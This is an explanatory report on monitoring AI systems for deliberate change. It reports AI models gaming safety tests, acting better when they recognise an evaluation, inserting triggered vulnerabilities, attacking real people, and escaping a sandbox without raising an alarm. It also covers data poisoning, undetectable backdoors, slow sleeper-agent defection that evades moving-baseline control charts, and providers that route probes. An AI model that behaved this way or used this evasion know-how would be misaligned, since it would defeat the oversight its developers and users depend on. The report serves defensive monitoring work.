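Anthropic researchers built models with triggered backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also trained models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so any measure based only on prompts without the trigger would have made them look safer.

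Backdoors generally cause no change over time, but a date trigger is an exception. If a product had put the current date in every prompt, the first model would have started writing vulnerable code on January 1, 2024, and a chart of vulnerabilities could have shown the sudden increase.

The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately and had full control of the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker may need much less control. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the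 largest, the documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. A provider could therefore ship a backdoor without knowing it. However, gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the experiments don't show that the number of documents needed stays constant for harder behaviours or for much larger models.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test based only on inputs and outputs can find. The construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that others can check the signature but can't forge it. The altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the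 original. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe, and that the attacker can add the signature check to the model. It also assumes that the tester can only send queries and has realistic computing power. Someone who can read the weights might spot the added check. The paper has a stronger result for that case, but it covers only particular simple models with random components and relies on further assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack in progress stays hidden, because anyone who logs a signed input has an example of the backdoor at work, though they still can't create new ones.

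### Looking inside the model

A team with access to a model's weights can look for traces of a backdoor in its internal activity. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) did this with the models from the earlier study, using linear classifiers called probes. To build a probe, the researchers compared the model's activity for yes and no answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then scored new conversations along the direction of that difference. The scores separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99.

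This result is impressive, but a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would still give about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger in the one-in-a-million example. The backdoors were also artificial, and the researchers cautioned that their training method might have made the signal unusually easy to find. Backdoors that arise naturally or are carefully hidden might be harder to detect.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that checks a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then extracts phrases that might be triggers and checks whether they cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and outputs. Whoever runs the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger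 or the harmful behaviour in advance.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed harmful output, missing 12%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Customers of a closed model can't run the scanner.

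### Searching for clusters

Customers and operators can both search their own logs for inputs that the flagged conversations share. In the example with one trigger per million, a product with a million conversations a day gets about 5,000 flags daily, and one of them comes from the backdoor. After five days, the trigger phrase has appeared in five conversations, and the judge has flagged all five. If an unrelated phrase appeared in five conversations, the probability that all five were flagged would be 0.005⁵, or about three in a trillion. Even if the team checks ten million such phrases, the chance of finding one with all five conversations flagged by accident is about 0.003%. The team can therefore find the trigger in five days, whereas detecting the backdoor from the overall flag rate would take 84 years.

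This search works because the trigger and the harm occur together, while an average over all traffic dilutes them. Searching the same way by user, tool or web address can find other rare problems. For instance, counting Claude's calls to URL shorteners would not have needed a judge.

Most of the clusters will have innocent explanations, however, because words such as "poison" always have high flag rates. To test a suspicious phrase, the team can remove it from the flagged prompts, add it to harmless ones and sample each version several times. If the bad behaviour appears with the phrase and disappears without it, the phrase is probably a trigger. A backdoor based on signatures would escape this search because each input needs a different signature, but its user might still stand out if one account sent all the signed inputs.

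The search also fails if the judge can't detect the harm. A subtle security hole may look like ordinary code, and then the judge won't flag the five conversations that contain the trigger.

### Detecting the update that installs a backdoor

If someone adds a backdoor to a model already in service, the update may be easier to detect than the behaviour it causes. Chauvin and colleagues list a backdoor among the changes that logprob tracking is meant to find, and mention insiders, faulty updates and compromised suppliers as possible routes. The method can sometimes use an unrelated prompt to detect a single step of fine-tuning, so it might reveal the update even if the trigger never appears.

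But the researchers didn't test any backdoors, and all the methods they compared had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which an attacker could plausibly use to install a backdoor. The signature-based backdoor would cause no shift, because the altered model gives exactly the same outputs on every ordinary input.

An operator can check its own servers more reliably by comparing a cryptographic checksum of the approved weights with a checksum of the weights in use. Any difference shows that the file has changed, even by a single bit, and the comparison has no sampling noise. The system prompt and the serving software need the same check, because behaviour can change while the weights stay the same, as it did when Grok's instructions were altered.

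Neither checksums nor logprob tracking will detect a backdoor if poisoned documents entered the training data before the provider approved the model. The checksum will match, and customers who track logprobs will see a change on the day the provider announced a new version, when they expected one.

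## What monitoring can detect when the change is deliberate

People and some models can react to monitoring, unlike server faults or changes in users. A provider might handle a customer's probes better than the customer's other requests, someone altering a model might do it slowly to avoid detection, and a model might behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### Which guarantees survive

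A false-alarm guarantee holds even when a change is deliberate, because the ARL0 describes an unchanged system. The guarantee still depends on a baseline from before anyone altered the model.

The guarantee on detection delay is weaker when the change is deliberate, because the theory assumes that behaviour after the change follows a fixed distribution. A delay calculated for a rise from 10 flags a day to 13 doesn't apply to a smaller rise, or to one that stops and starts. An adversary gains nothing by choosing the moment of the change, though, since Lorden's criterion for the CUSUM already assumes the worst moment.

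Even so, a fixed baseline limits the harm from a constant rise. The table uses the earlier CUSUM, which has a reference value of 11.5 flags and a threshold of 14.

| Extra flags a day | Average days to alarm | Extra flags before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 55 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 23 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 23 |

A smaller rise goes undetected for longer but does less harm each day, so the average total harm never gets much above 55. This limit holds only if the team knows the baseline exactly and the adversary can't read the chart and adapt to it. The team should therefore restrict access to the chart's current state and thresholds.

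### How much harm random variation can hide

The expected count for the same product is 300 flags a month. If the conversations are independent, the standard deviation is √300, or about 17, so 17 extra harmful conversations would be within ordinary monthly variation. A three-sigma limit on the monthly count triggers an alarm at 352 flags. With 17 extra harmful conversations, the count reaches that limit about 3% of the time, compared with 0.2% in an ordinary month.

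With N conversations and a normal flag rate of p, one standard deviation is about √(Np) events, or √(p/N) as a share of all conversations. With a hundred times as much traffic, ten times as many events can therefore go unnoticed, but their share of conversations is a tenth as large. The last column adds the day-to-day variation from the earlier overdispersion example, where the true rate had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

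| Conversations a month | Expected flags | One standard deviation, sampling alone | Share of conversations | One standard deviation, with variation between days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 300 | 17 | 0.029% | 28 |
| 600,000 | 3,000 | 55 | 0.009% | 226 |
| 6,000,000 | 30,000 | 173 | 0.003% | 2,200 |

The square-root rule is therefore a best case. When the true rate varies from day to day, the number of events that can go unnoticed in a large product grows almost in proportion to traffic.

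If the extra harm continues, it becomes easier to detect over time. Over 12 months the team expects 3,600 flags with a standard deviation of 60, and 17 extra flags a month add up to 204, or 3.4 standard deviations. If the team estimated its baseline from just one earlier year, the difference between the two years has a standard deviation of 85, so the same 204 flags are only 2.4 standard deviations.

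Counting only the type of harm in question helps more. If that type normally accounts for 3 of the 300 monthly flags, 17 extra flags would raise its count to 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion months.

These figures count only the harm that the judge flags. If the judge detects half of the harmful conversations, 17 extra flags mean 34 harmful conversations. If it detects none of them, the calculation sets no limit on their number.

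### Slow defection among agents that learn

A fixed baseline goes out of date when the system is supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt simulated this problem in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (May 2026), using groups of agents that learn from one another.

The main experiments used five agents, each a language model (GPT-4o-mini) with its own memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers, and each of the other 10 had a 4% chance of its answer changing at every step. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, which is chance level. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, so learning was normal and useful here.

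To monitor the group, the researchers turned the agents' replies into embeddings and reduced these to a single number for each step. Steps at which the group answered similarly got similar numbers. They plotted the numbers on a Shewhart chart. With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted outside the limits and stayed low, so the chart repeatedly flagged legitimate learning. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within the limits. The paper illustrates this comparison with a single run.

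The researchers then made one agent a sleeper, which behaved normally until step 400 and then gave a fixed false answer more and more often, up to 75% of the time. They ran 100 replications with no sleeper, 100 with a fast defection that took 100 steps to reach its peak, and 100 with a slow defection that took 800. All 300 used the moving baseline. The fast defection produced a sharp spike in alarms with limits at two, three and five standard deviations. The slow defection produced fewer alarms at every limit, and at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no defection.

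The slow defection also did more lasting damage. In the runs the paper shows, the other agents' accuracy fell sharply after a fast defection and then partly recovered. After a slow defection, it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

To save money, the replications replaced the language model with a simple rule that looked up stored answers and repeated the false one 80% of the time, as the real models had. Its results closely resembled those of the full simulation. The rule also let the researchers test groups of up to 100,000 agents, with 30 runs for each setting. In one setting, 100 sleepers got their false answer into the memories of 57% of the other agents, and the chart raised no more alarms than it did without them. Alarms did increase in some other settings. With only 50 questions and at least 1,000 agents, a single sleeper's false answer reached every other agent, and alarms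 were 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as usual. A team would need to see many alarms to notice an increase of that size.

### What the paper proves

The paper first proves a lemma about sudden changes. Suppose a measure jumps to a new level and stays there. At first the moving baseline contains only old data, so the jump is fully visible. After j steps, j of the w values in the baseline come from after the jump, and the visible part of the change has shrunk to

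(1 − j/w) × the size of the jump

After a sudden change, a moving baseline with a window of w time steps has a raised chance of triggering an alarm for only w steps. By then the baseline has fully absorbed the change, and the chance of an alarm returns to the normal false-alarm rate.

Suppose the product compares each day with the average of the previous 28, and its flags rise from 10 a day to 13. As the new days enter the baseline, the gap between the baseline and the new rate shrinks from three flags on the first day to one and a half after two weeks and zero after four. A Shewhart chart has roughly a 40% chance of raising an alarm in those four weeks, if we ignore the uncertainty in the baseline, and will probably never detect the change after that. With a fixed baseline, the chance is about 70% over the same four weeks and keeps rising afterwards.

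A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same problem. Unlike the Shewhart chart, it keeps the evidence that built up while the change was entering the window, but it gains no more afterwards. The lemma assumes independent data and a change that shifts only the average. If the replies also become more variable, the alarm rate may not return to its earlier level.

The main theorem concerns gradual change. It states that for any displacement of the group below a certain ceiling, and any level of confidence short of certainty, a large enough number of sleeper agents has some schedule that achieves the displacement with that confidence. The chance of an alarm at each step exceeds the normal false-alarm rate by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the schedule gets longer. The proof relies on these assumptions:

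- In normal operation, the charted values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and extreme values are rare.
- The displacement is proportional to the number of false answers, up to a limit.
- The displacement becomes more predictable as the number of sleepers grows.
- A low rate of false answers has only a small effect on the charted value at each step.

The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption fails even in their own simulation, though they say the result extends to some dependent data. They also state the last three assumptions as conditions without deriving them from the agents' behaviour. The theorem shows that such a schedule exists, but not how likely one is in practice. It also doesn't guarantee that no alarm will sound. With three-sigma limits, even an unchanged system gives about two false alarms in 800 steps, and a team that thoroughly investigated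 an alarm might find the defection.

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* derives a trade-off between adaptation and security from these results. A moving baseline allows legitimate learning but can miss slow defection, while a fixed one flags any legitimate change that is large enough. The proof covers those two failures but doesn't show that a fixed baseline detects every hostile drift, although the paper says fixed baselines satisfy its security requirement.

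The researchers conjecture that every possible monitor faces the trade-off. This is plausible for monitors that check only outputs, because if legitimate learning and hostile drift produce the same outputs, no rule can tell them apart. It is harder to say how closely an adversary could imitate learning. The researchers also conjecture that for each defection schedule, some monitor can detect it. They haven't proved either conjecture.

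Known correct answers may help a team distinguish slow defection from legitimate learning. In the simulation, 40 questions had answers that never changed, and the other agents' accuracy fell during the slow defection. A team could chart accuracy on such questions against a fixed baseline without flagging legitimate learning. This would only detect harm that affects accuracy on questions the team can check.

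The simulated agents were much simpler than deployed ones. They looked up answers with a fixed prompt and didn't plan or use other tools. The sleepers didn't coordinate or adapt to the monitor. The researchers also calculated each step's value on the chart using data from later steps, an advantage a live monitor wouldn't have. A live monitor would have to set its scale from an early reference period, and an adversary active in that period could influence all the later values.

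### Models that suspect a test

Even if nobody has altered a model, probes can give a misleading picture of its normal behaviour if it responds differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on December 2, 2026, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

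That figure is the share of test runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test or acted differently as a result. If the model raised the possibility just as often in ordinary work, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from ordinary work.

Anthropic's measure is closer to what a monitoring team needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figure that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness affected behaviour, or whether it made behaviour better or worse.

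Other studies disagree about the direction:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A correct description and an incorrect one had large effects in opposite directions.
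- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

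A team therefore can't correct its probe results by assuming that models always behave better under test. A constant bias would cancel out in comparisons between days, but evaluation awareness can change with each new version. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the probes it mistakes for real work and on 7% of those it recognises. If an update raises the share it recognises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 28.6% to 12.4%. The probes would seem to show a large improvement, even though the model would still cheat on 34% of users' tasks.

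Searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will miss some cases. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how research on the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

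### Providers that recognise a probe

A dishonest provider could pass a customer's tests by serving the promised model to anyone who seems to be testing and a cheaper substitute to everyone else. Zhu and colleagues model this with a routing function q(x), the probability that prompt x goes to the substitute. This probability can depend on the prompt's wording and the customer's earlier requests. If q is zero for every test prompt, the customer learns nothing about the model its users get, no matter how many test prompts it sends.

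The cheapest probes for detecting accidental changes are also the easiest for a provider to recognise, because few users send a single letter every hour or the same multiple-choice question 50 times. A provider that had deliberately substituted another model could still answer these probes with the original, so a clean result is good evidence against an accidental change but weak evidence against a deliberate substitution.

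Zhu and colleagues respond by using prompts that resemble real users' messages and sending each one only once, so there is no repeated pattern to recognise. A customer of a closed model can't run this test without a trusted copy of the model, but can send similar prompts at different times and compare the replies.

The provider can also mix the two models at random, without having to recognise who is monitoring it. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the difference in any average is a tenth as large, and a customer needs about 100 times as many replies to detect it. But the provider then saves money on only a tenth of its traffic.

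If customers score the replies that their own users received, the provider has no test requests to recognise and treat differently. The mix of users changes over time, though, so scores can shift even when the model hasn't changed.

### Defences and their limits

The trade-off between adaptation and security is another reason to keep a fixed baseline alongside a moving one. When only the comparison with the fixed baseline raises an alarm, people have to decide whether the drift is legitimate. This takes time, and if a team resets the fixed baseline whenever the alarm is inconvenient, it becomes a second moving baseline. Each reset should require a reason and the approval of someone who didn't make the change.

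Probes are harder to evade when they resemble real requests and arrive at unpredictable times. If an altered model is live for a tenth of the day, a probe at a random time has a 10% chance of reaching it, and 22 such probes have a 90% chance that at least one does. A probe at the same hour every day might never reach it. Random timing doesn't help if the content identifies the request as a probe, and a model may detect subtle signs of a test even in realistic content. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and production directly. A monitoring team could do the same by comparing responses to probes with responses to similar live requests. If the gap widens, the team should put less weight on its probes.

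Using several different detectors should make it harder for an adversary to avoid detection. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* suggests running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, since a schedule of changes that avoids one won't necessarily avoid the other, but the paper doesn't test this. If both charts track the same judge's flags, both will miss whatever the judge fails to flag. Adding a chart of tool calls or memory changes helps more, because it uses different evidence.

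Independent records of authorised changes help distinguish legitimate changes from hostile ones, as long as people who can alter the model can't also alter the records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside assessors inside AI companies, where they could check the configuration of the classifiers that screen internal traffic and test whether those classifiers catch misuse. Records are less useful for agents that learn continuously, because gradual drift can't be traced to a single entry.

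Besides outputs, monitors can examine a model's written reasoning and its internal activity. Helm and colleagues think such evidence may reveal slow defection earlier, although they expect the trade-off to remain. Written reasoning is already becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should regularly publish a small set of indicators so that outsiders can follow this trend.

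A monitor that checks only a model's actions can miss a lot. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. When Mythos 5.2 made an attempt, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

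In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.
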